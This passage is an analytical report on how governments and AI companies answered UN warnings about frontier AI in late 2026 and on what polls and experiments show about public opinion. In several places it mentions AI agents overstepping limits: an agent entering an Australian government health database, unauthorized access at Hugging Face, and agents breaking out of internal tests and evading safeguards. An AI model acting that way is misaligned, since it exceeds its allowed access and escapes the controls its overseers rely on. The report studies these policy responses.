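Coverage of danger could increase without exaggeration, because AI became more capable over those years and many researchers became more worried. Finding exaggeration requires comparing each story with its source. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) did this for health news, using 462 press releases from leading British universities and 668 news stories about the same research. They found that 81% of stories exaggerated a claim about cause and effect when the press release did, compared with 18% when it did not.

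The study can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, and a UN launch is not a medical trial. But its findings fit what happened in July, when most of the wording in the headlines can be traced to a press release that reporters had before anyone spoke. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated press releases got more coverage. The UN could probably have printed Bengio's remark about a possible plateau next to his sentence on catastrophic harm without losing many readers. Reuters would then have had both in time for its first story.

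## How governments and companies have answered UN warnings

Governments and AI companies usually hear the UN's warnings directly, because their representatives attend the meetings where they are given. They argue mostly about whether each country, a group of willing countries, the companies or the UN should deal with the dangers of advanced AI. Few of them reply that it is harmless. In the autumn of 2026, leaders and companies signed several texts on the subject within about ten weeks, none of them legally binding.

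### The American objection

The United States has the firmest position. At the Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said his country totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 experts whom António Guterres had proposed for the Scientific Panel. The United States and Paraguay voted no, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 countries did not vote. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel anyway, as did China and Russia.

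The objection applies poorly to this panel, since its members are not allowed to prescribe policy. It makes more sense as an objection to what could follow from the panel's work. The IPCC began work in 1988, and governments adopted a climate treaty four years later. A government that doesn't want a treaty on AI has a reason to oppose scientists whose reports might lead to one.

When Kratsios returned to the Council in September 2026, he warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University. He also said that fast progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, as 新华网 reported.

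This reflects a view of AI as a race. President Trump said that same month that the United States and China were in a competition with a winner, a loser and no "second place". Anyone who believes this will see a shared rule as a handicap for whoever is ahead. Trust is also a problem, because an American official can reasonably ask how anybody would know that a Chinese laboratory was following the same rule. Guterres drew the opposite conclusion from the competition, telling the Council that "the world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

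The strongest objection to the American case is that other countries also bear the risk. Australians, for example, have no vote on how the United States regulates OpenAI, but on the day of the Council meeting their prime minister disclosed that one of the company's agents had got into a government database of health statistics.

The American government does accept some cooperation, as long as it is narrow and doesn't run through the UN. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in the same week, the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. This could be very useful if an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing had to work out within hours whether it was under attack. But Trump seemed unenthusiastic. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said a few days later.

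### China and Russia

China supports a UN role in governing AI. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasts China's call for shared global governance with the American refusal. The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Council to give development and security equal weight, a position that also appeals to many poorer countries.

China has also been promoting its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials present it as compatible with the UN, and it may be. But a host country that designs an organisation and chooses its first members will have more influence in it than in the General Assembly.

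China was also not among the first published signatories of either international statement that leaders signed that autumn. Both statements call for outside testing of frontier models, and one also calls for verification. Supporting the UN commits China to little as long as the UN cannot inspect Chinese laboratories.

Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide how. He wanted international talks to be inclusive, between governments and based on consensus. Under consensus a single government can block a decision, so in practice this would leave nearly everything to national governments. Russia and the United States describe the UN very differently, but their positions on this question are quite similar.

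### The Norwegian and Finnish call

Warnings about AI led Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, to begin contacting other leaders about the technology in September 2026, according to the Norwegian news agency NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). The week before, Evan Hubinger, a researcher who leads a team at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of AI development. Støre said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of what they made.

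He and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published their appeal on 21 September. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on one page and makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
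- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has the expertise to evaluate AI.
- UN Member States should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The third request goes well beyond anything the UN does now. Governments might set a threshold by agreeing in advance to meet once a model can break into a well-defended network without human help, so that they don't have to argue during a crisis about whether to meet. The leaders did not propose any thresholds or name anyone to do the measuring, which are the most difficult parts.

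The first request also has a gap. It calls for companies to develop procedures that include mandatory tests, but not for governments to require those tests by law, so a company can drop a test it has imposed on itself.

At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the Finnish president's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and listed the big AI powers that had not signed: the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed.

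Some of the missing countries had their own plans. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20 group of large economies. France was about to chair the Security Council meeting and hosted its own conference in November. Leaders who want credit for an agreement may be reluctant to become the twenty-third to sign someone else's.

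Norway has since promised to put frontier AI safety first when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Norway can keep this promise by itself.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, six days after the Council meeting, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of America's largest AI companies. The AP story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is part of SpaceX.

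Each company promised to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and have a board committee read the results. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also mentions protections against AI systems gaining unauthorized access, as happened at Hugging Face in July. Trump said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise".

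He called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, although the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

An outside audit could catch a company that ignores its own rules, but the company writes those rules. If its handbook is wrong, an agent could get out of a test environment even after an auditor confirmed that the environment was sealed off exactly as the handbook required. AP also noted that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had previously promised them.

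Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Experts disagreed about how much the accord matters. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

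Trump had also told government agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This probably explains the strange American proposal to put the new term into the ITU's resolution on AI.

### What companies ask for and what they sign

Sam Altman's remarks to the Security Council had sounded quite different from the text that OpenAI signed six days later. "The most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone," he said, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He asked governments for a fast and accurate system for reporting incidents, and for secure channels where governments, technical experts and the operators of power grids and similar services could share information about new threats. Amodei asked for ways for states to assess frontier models and verify compliance with agreements,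 according to Xinhua.

None of the steps AP describes in the White House accord involves another government, so a company's speech at the UN is a poor guide to what it has committed to. The speeches could still be sincere, since a company can want international rules and sign a weaker domestic text in the meantime. Amodei said at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

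The companies also disagree about how fast to develop AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that leading figures linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. All five companies signed the accord in Washington, so it can't have settled that disagreement.

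On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which may have been the most expensive response that autumn. Altman said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI made the decision without signing any agreement and can reverse it on its own.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted France's conference on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Around 50 people took part, many of them by video, and the conference produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Call is much longer than the Norwegian and Finnish text and, unlike that text, has companies as signatories.

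The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by Government.nl, has three parts. In the first, policymakers, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The second part covers who is responsible for what, and the third covers sharing information about incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

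In its most useful promise, developers commit to having a way to stop models that they run, "including during training and internal use". Internal use matters here because OpenAI's agents broke out during internal tests. The promise covers only operations within a developer's control, so it excludes copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Developers acknowledge that users can remove the safeguards from such a model, but they make no specific promise about that danger.

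Other parts of the text are heavily hedged. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence adds "as appropriate". They promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which means little in a country where no authority has done so. The signatories see value in exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help.

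The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that urgently need results. The copy in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy add verification to the list, but the commitments that follow contain no method for it.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacked teeth. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that it sets no shared limits on risk. If two companies ran the same test and both found that their model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, they would report the result in the same format, but one could cancel its release while the other went ahead.

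The list of signatories changed quickly. On 9 November the Canadian page listed six states, ten companies and four civil society organisations, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. A day later the Dutch page listed nine states and nine companies. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, while Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, was no longer listed, without explanation. According to Macron, 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders had signed by 23 November.

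The United States had not signed by 10 November, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. China, Google and Meta had not signed either, nor had Germany, which had signed the earlier call.

| | Norwegian and Finnish call | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Signatories | 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November | Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders by 23 November |
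| Notable absences | United States, China and India; at first also Britain, France and Japan (22 September) | Every other government; Microsoft is not among the names AP gives | United States, China, Google and Meta (10 November) |
| Outside checks | Independent evaluation, with enough access to assess the risks | An auditor checks each company's own controls | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" |
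| Role for the UN | Members explore a new institution | None reported | None, though the text mentions the Security Council meeting |

OpenAI and Anthropic signed in both Washington and Paris. Google and Meta signed only the American text, which involves no foreign government. Their reasons are not public, but a company that expects little regulation at home has an obvious motive to avoid promises abroad.

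### The Bridgetown summit

Small states had a different complaint, that most countries have no way to check whether companies keep their promises. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, illustrated this with World Bank figures, reported in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). High-income countries have 500 cyber incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. A hospital in a low-income country might therefore have no team to call if an AI agent got into its records.

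Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held the Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November to narrow this gap. Mottley argued there that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people. This is a good argument against treating capacity as a development issue and safety as a separate issue for rich countries.

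The UN had expected about 150 participants, but 新华网 reports that more than 250 came from governments, technology companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society groups. The meeting was partly online, so the higher figure may include remote participants. The organisers had announced ministers from Norway and Finland, members of the Scientific Panel, a senior American diplomat and several Chinese experts. One roundtable covered access, inclusion and the range of languages that AI can handle.

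Military uses were off the agenda, as they are for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, but Guterres discussed them in a conversation with Mottley. He said that the capacity to turn AI into weapons was concentrated in two countries and a few companies, and that a machine choosing whom to kill was "absolutely unacceptable".

### A framework without a treaty

At the end of the summit, Guterres called on Member States to discuss a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN News story, lists six elements:

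- safety measures that countries have in common
- similar ways of testing AI systems
- clear standards and safeguards
- a minimum of transparency
- independent checks on advanced models, including evaluation and oversight
- help for every country to carry out the other five

The first five overlap heavily with what Norway, Finland and France had already asked for. The sixth gets more weight here than in either of the other texts. Guterres also wanted countries to report serious incidents and near misses to one another, as airlines do when two planes almost collide, so that each country could learn without having a disaster of its own.

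Accounts differ on the timetable Guterres proposed for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. UN News says he asked governments to begin discussions. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop the framework within a year, and the Brussels Times says he asked them to establish it by next year. The UN's own wording is the most modest and is probably the safest guide to what governments will feel obliged to do.

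Gill had described it beforehand as a framework that countries could use to build their own national safety systems. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and governments can spend years negotiating one. A regulation needs an authority that can enforce it, and the UN has no such authority over AI companies. A framework is closer to a shared manual. A ministry in a small country could take a definition of a serious incident or a standard form for test reports from it instead of writing its own.

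Gill's description was also good diplomacy. The American government objects to global governance, and it would be hard to persuade its diplomats to discuss a treaty. A document that each country may adapt as it likes is much less threatening. Guterres accepted that no single model would suit every country.

The drawback is that nobody has to follow the framework. This is hard to reconcile with the fifth element, the independent, credible oversight Guterres wants, because an overseer without legal powers can see only what a company agrees to show. National laws could grant those powers, but the countries that most need the framework have the least influence over the companies.

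### Mottley's cut-off power

When asked during the summit, Mottley agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale", she explained, that a buyer can say, "that's it. No more."

The Paris Call gives the developer the off switch, whereas Mottley wants the customer to have one. A customer's switch is quite feasible for services that people in Barbados buy. A contract could require a company to suspend a ministry's account, or every account in the country, within an hour of an official request. The government would need to think hard before making that request, since a hospital might by then depend on the same model.

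But the switch would not help the bank in the first question. Barbados has not bought the agent as a service, and the attack comes from a server in another country, so cutting off local customers would not stop it. Compensation would be more useful to the bank. The signatories in Paris recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm across borders, but they did not agree on who pays.

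Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, also has little to bargain with. Macron offered a possible remedy in a video message to the summit, arguing that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to get access to markets. If the EU made this a condition, small states could attach their own demands to it. But European governments seem very unlikely to shut out Google because it hadn't signed, and France could not do it alone because it shares a single market with the rest of the EU.

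Brad Smith of Microsoft, also speaking by video, said AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it needed to spread faster in the global South. This combination of views suits Microsoft, which sells AI services, but it is also roughly what many developing countries have been asking for.

### The Call to Action

The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, to give every country a basic level of computing power.

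Caribbean universities, for example, could use a shared pool to test how an open-weight model answers medical questions in local creoles, which few companies are likely to do for them. They would still need the developer's permission to examine a closed frontier model. The published accounts of the Call to Action mention no sums of money, and Guterres's Global Fund for AI is still a proposal.

Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the Norwegian and Finnish call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Ranne had an interest in saying so, but her claim is backed by Mottley's report that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The request for money still seems to have been more prominent.

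### Cause or stage?

UN experts' warnings that autumn came before leaders' commitments, but may not have prompted them. The text drafted in Paris did list the Security Council meeting among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork", but France had called that meeting, so Macron's government was partly crediting its own earlier work.

The evidence suggests that UN warnings did not prompt the Norwegian and Finnish call. Støre was already phoning his colleagues by 16 September, which NTB links to warnings from people inside AI companies. The Scientific Panel's brief on runaway agents came out on the same day as the call, too late to have inspired it. The panel's July report may have contributed, but the leaders did not cite it. They referred to AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards in tests and got into real systems, incidents they would have known about without the UN.

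The UN probably had even less influence on the White House accord. AP describes the meeting as an effort to address Americans' fears about AI, at a time when voters of both parties were fighting data centres in their towns. The incident channel with China resulted from a state visit.

The UN contributed mainly through the General Assembly, which brings most of the world's leaders to one city in the same week. This gave Støre and Stubb a deadline and an audience, and probably helped them get signatures from Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, which a purely European appeal might have lacked. The General Assembly was also a natural setting for the request to UN Member States for a new international institution.

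Gill seemed to see Bridgetown in the same way. He said that the summit "capitalises on that momentum", referring to the two calls and leaders' speeches in September. Of the autumn's developments, only the summit and the proposal for a framework clearly would not have happened without the UN. If governments start work on the framework in 2027, the UN will have a much stronger claim to have prompted government action. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade them.

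## What is known about the effect on public understanding

Governments and AI companies can hear UN warnings directly at the meetings, but few other people can. The ITU counted over 12,000 participants at its week of digital meetings in Geneva in July 2026, or about one for every 80,000 of the more than a billion people who use AI. If the meetings changed what ordinary people think, they did so mainly through journalists who wrote about them, officials who went home and drafted guidance for schools, or teachers who showed classes the video of the robot press conference.

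"An effect on the public" can mean four things, and evidence for one of them says little about the others.

| Possible effect | What would count as evidence | What is easily mistaken for it |
|---|---|---|
| People hear of a meeting | More people can pick it from a list that also contains an invented meeting | The number of participants |
| They learn something true | More people correctly answer a factual question, such as whether the UN can ban an AI model | People's own rating of how well they understand AI |
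| They become more or less worried | The same people answer the same question differently afterwards, and a comparison group does not | A rise in alarming headlines |
| They change whom they trust to govern AI | People move between named choices, such as the UN, their own government and companies | A good opinion of the UN in general |

The definition of the second effect has to include the word "true", because a visitor who meets a friendly robot and leaves believing that it has intentions has changed her mind without learning anything.

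Most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from polls that researchers ran for other reasons, experiments with written warnings, and studies of climate summits.

### Did people look it up?

Online searches roughly indicate whether an event made people curious. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through several big events, including the 2023 statement in which the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

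The Bletchley summit was not a UN meeting, but a prime minister, an American vice-president and Elon Musk attended. If it didn't prompt people to search online, two days of three-minute speeches in Geneva probably didn't either. Search figures miss a lot, though, because someone can watch a report on the evening news and never look anything up, or type a different query, such as "is AI dangerous". Trippenbach and colleagues also want campaigners to talk less about extinction, so the search figures suit their argument.

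Counts of news stories and video views are similarly limited as measures of public understanding. Story counts measure what journalists wrote, and view counts may include many people who stopped watching after ten seconds.

### Worry has hardly moved since 2023

The polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 people under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April 2026. On average, 50% said that products using AI made them nervous and 51% said that they made them excited, and many people felt both.

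Ipsos has asked people for five years whether AI makes them nervous. Nervousness has risen in every country surveyed, but nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after ChatGPT appeared. Since then, the share of people who say they are nervous has been 63% or 64% every year in the United States and between 61% and 65% in Britain.

During those years the Security Council held its first formal meetings on AI, the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel, and the AI for Good summit returned to Geneva. A large and lasting effect on worry therefore seems unlikely, at least in those two countries. It's still possible, because expert warnings might have frightened some people while daily use of a chatbot reassured others, and the two effects could have cancelled out. The latest survey also ended before the panel's first report, the break-in at Hugging Face and the Bridgetown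 summit, so it can't show their effects.

The survey also shows why people's own ratings are a poor test of knowledge. On average, 72% said they had a good understanding of what AI is, but only 55% said they knew which products use it. The share claiming a good understanding was 89% in Indonesia and 48% in Japan, a gap that probably has more to do with how readily people in each country claim to understand something than with what they know.

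People can also tell a pollster that AI makes them nervous without thinking about it much otherwise. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. When respondents ranked a list of problems, AI came below unemployment, war, mental health and climate change.

### What a warning does to the person who reads it

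Experiments can show more than polls because the researcher decides who sees the warning. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

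In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, the headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. On a ten-point scale, the evidence was weaker. So a handful of headlines can have a small effect, but Hoes and Gilardi measured it immediately and didn't test whether it lasted.

The study mainly examined the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. It found no consistent sign of this. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, and continued to do so after reading headlines about existential risk. This is fairly good evidence about individual readers, but it does not answer the same complaint about conferences, where time spent on runaway agents leaves less for other topics.

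Longer texts can have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a packet of three articles on the catastrophic dangers of AI. Afterwards, these readers had a less favorable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The first result is more reliable because the researchers asked the same question before and after. Their two questions about safety testing differed, which could explain part of the change. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, although the articles were about dangers on that scale.

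Hou and colleagues had set out to study wording. They gave 718 other people neutral articles that either did or did not describe AI in human terms, for instance as something that "thinks". The wording made little or no difference. If that also holds outside the experiment, reporters who write that a model "wants" something may do less damage than critics fear, and the choice of story matters more than the wording.

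The closest thing to a UN event in these studies is a book talk. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then put objections to him for about 35 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of them did not change their answer.

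People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. This might matter for the UN, since a minister who first hears about loss of control in Geneva is more like the newcomers than the experts.

But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with that title, and its starting estimate was ten times the median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker helped write it. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even when they answer anonymously.

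The Harvard audience heard both warnings and objections, as delegates would if the Security Council invited Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun on the same day. To measure the effect of the disagreement itself, Kestin and Soares would have needed a second audience that heard only the talk.

In all three studies, the answers also can't be marked as right or wrong. Someone who goes from 50% to 57% has become more worried, but may not understand more. Questions about what an AI agent did at Hugging Face, or which points experts dispute, would test understanding.

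Worry doesn't necessarily lead to action. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about extinction had the least in every demographic group. This is compatible with the other experiments, because a headline can make a danger seem more real without making anyone write to their representative. The results also suggest that António Guterres's child safety pledge had a better chance of interesting the public than the panel's brief on loss of control.

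### Whom people want in charge

Pollsters have asked about the UN and about AI governance, but often in separate questions. *Many across 37 countries view the UN favorably* (Fagan and Armeli, 2026) reports on Pew Research Center interviews with 45,658 people between February and May 2026. In the median country, 55% had a favourable opinion of the UN and 37% an unfavourable one. Devex's *Public backs global cooperation as trust in institutions falters* cites a poll for the Rockefeller Foundation in which 58% of more than 35,000 people said they trusted the UN. Neither figure is about AI, and people who admire the UN for other work, such as running refugee camps, might still not want it involved with language models.

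Pew has also asked people whom they trust to regulate AI. In *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*, Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) found that a median of 55% across 25 countries trusted their own country to do it well, with the most trust in India and the least in Greece. Pew also asked about the EU, the United States and China, but not the UN (Pew Research Center, *How People Around the World View AI*, 2025).

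Two large experiments fill part of this gap. Both asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, which let researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan, India and China in the summer of 2024. Across these countries, people preferred UN-led proposals to those led by the EU, the United States, China, or India and Brazil together. They also liked agreements with many members and some means of enforcement, which the UN's own meetings have not produced.

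Every proposal in that experiment was international, so it did not compare the UN with national governments. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, added that comparison in December 2025, with 14,239 people in seven countries. Overall, people slightly preferred international regulation, by about three percentage points. They cared much more about the aim of the rules, preferring safety to innovation by 12 points.

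Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, which governments have excluded from the remit of both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

Americans' answers about AI governance depend on the question. In another American survey, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, respondents chose among six options for overseeing AI, including the US government, a private company and no oversight. They preferred multinational and public-private partnerships. But Li (2025), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, found that both Americans and Chinese trusted their own government most on AI and the rival government least. Americans may well find a multinational partnership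 less appealing when they remember that it would include China.

These surveys record opinion at one moment, so although the UN may have an advantage with the public on AI, they don't show that its meetings created it. The UN's general reputation has, if anything, been getting worse. Fagan and Armeli report that favourable views of the UN have fallen in ten countries since Pew last asked there and risen only in Sri Lanka. In Nigeria they fell from 80% to 63% in one year. The causes probably have little to do with AI, but a fall of 17 points could easily hide a small gain from a successful summit.

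The effect of a warning may also depend on who gives it. In the United States, 76% of liberals and 35% of conservatives view the UN favourably, so a UN warning about AI might persuade liberals and annoy conservatives. Researchers could test this cheaply by showing people the same sentence about AI agents, credited to the UN for some, to a university for others and to no one for the rest.

### What happened after the climate summits

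The UN has held large climate conferences almost every year since 1995, so researchers have had time to study their effect on public opinion. News coverage of climate change is usually modest and jumps when a conference begins, but these jumps have not led to steady growth. The 2015 Paris summit was the largest until then, with more than 30,000 official participants, but it got less newspaper coverage than the failed Copenhagen summit six years earlier.

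For Brüggemann, De Silva-Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *The Appeasement Effect of a UN Climate Summit on the German Public*, Paris was a chance to follow individuals. They questioned the same 1,121 Germans two weeks before the summit, during it and four weeks after it. These were the main changes:

| Share of respondents who... | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| knew the summit's main aim | 28% | 36% | 36% |
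| could explain the two-degree limit on warming | 14% | 21% | 21% |
| knew that the world had not cut its emissions | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| believed a global agreement would work | 25% | 26% | 30% |
| wanted Germany to take a leading role | 61% | 56% | 56% |
| intended to become politically active | 28% | 24% | 27% |

People learned about the 2015 Paris climate summit but hardly anything about climate change itself. A month later, they still remembered the new facts, and their political intentions had largely recovered from a dip. Nearly a quarter had noticed no coverage during the summit, and almost 70% had not talked about it, looked for information or commented online. In Universität Hamburg's *The 2015 Paris Climate Conference* (2017), Michael Brüggemann says that climate change apparently couldn't compete with subjects like the refugee crisis.

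Brüggemann and colleagues concluded that the summit slightly reassured people instead of rousing them, because a global deal suggested that Germany and its citizens could relax. The same could happen with AI. Someone who hears that the UN is working on a "risk management framework" might reasonably assume that an agency will soon be inspecting laboratories, and worry less.

The German study had no comparison group, and people can learn the answers when they are asked the same questions three times. Bakaki and Bernauer's *Do Global Climate Summits Influence Public Awareness and Policy Preferences* used a control group to study the effect of the 2014 climate summit in Lima. They surveyed Americans online before the summit. During it, they sent randomly chosen participants two short texts about the summit, either hopeful or pessimistic, and sent the control group nothing. They then surveyed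 everyone again. In the final sample of 1,192 people, those who read either kind of text became more aware of climate change than the control group, especially if they had started with little awareness. Their opinions on what governments should do did not change.

The two studies are broadly consistent, and they suggest that a UN meeting on AI could make more people aware of the subject without teaching them much about it. But the comparison with climate is weak in several ways. The Global Dialogue gave journalists far less to report than Paris did, because it produced a summary by two ambassadors rather than a treaty. Germany was also a favourable case, since it had a strong green movement and the summit was in a neighbouring country.

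Other differences might make AI meetings more influential than climate meetings. By 2015 most Germans had settled views on climate change, whereas many people are still hearing the arguments about AI for the first time. They also use the technology themselves, which could make the news more interesting to them or could make them trust their own experience over an expert's. Unlike with climate change, an incident such as an AI breaking into a company two weeks after a conference can change opinion at about the same time as the meeting, which makes it much harder to separate their effects.

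### From three leaders to 135

Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the high-level week of the General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. Global Issues reports the figure without explaining how it was compiled. It isn't clear whether a passing mention counted, who qualified as a leader, or whether the 2017 count used the same rules. If each of the 135 spoke for a different Member State, they represented about 70% of the membership.

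Even with a generous margin of error, the increase is huge, so something changed among leaders. It is much less clear that the UN caused the change. Leaders would have talked more about AI even if the UN had never held a meeting on it. In September 2017, ChatGPT was still five years from release. By September 2026, a leader could have used a chatbot and read about runaway agents in the newspaper.

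Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*, reports that UN Secretary-General Guterres used his last address to the General Assembly, on 22 September, to urge leaders to regulate AI. His appeal gave presidents who spoke after him an obvious reason to mention the subject.

A count for every year would help explain the increase. If most of it came in 2023, ChatGPT would be the most likely cause. If most of it came in 2026, the cause could be the Global Dialogue or the break-in at Hugging Face, but the counts alone couldn't separate their effects because both happened in July. Researchers could also compare how much speeches have changed since 2025 among the 163 countries that sent delegations to the Dialogue and the 30 or so that didn't. Measuring the change would be fairer because the countries that went were probably more interested in AI to begin with.

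Mentioning AI in a speech also does not necessarily improve public understanding, because a leader can get it wrong and few citizens listen to the General Assembly.

### How to find out

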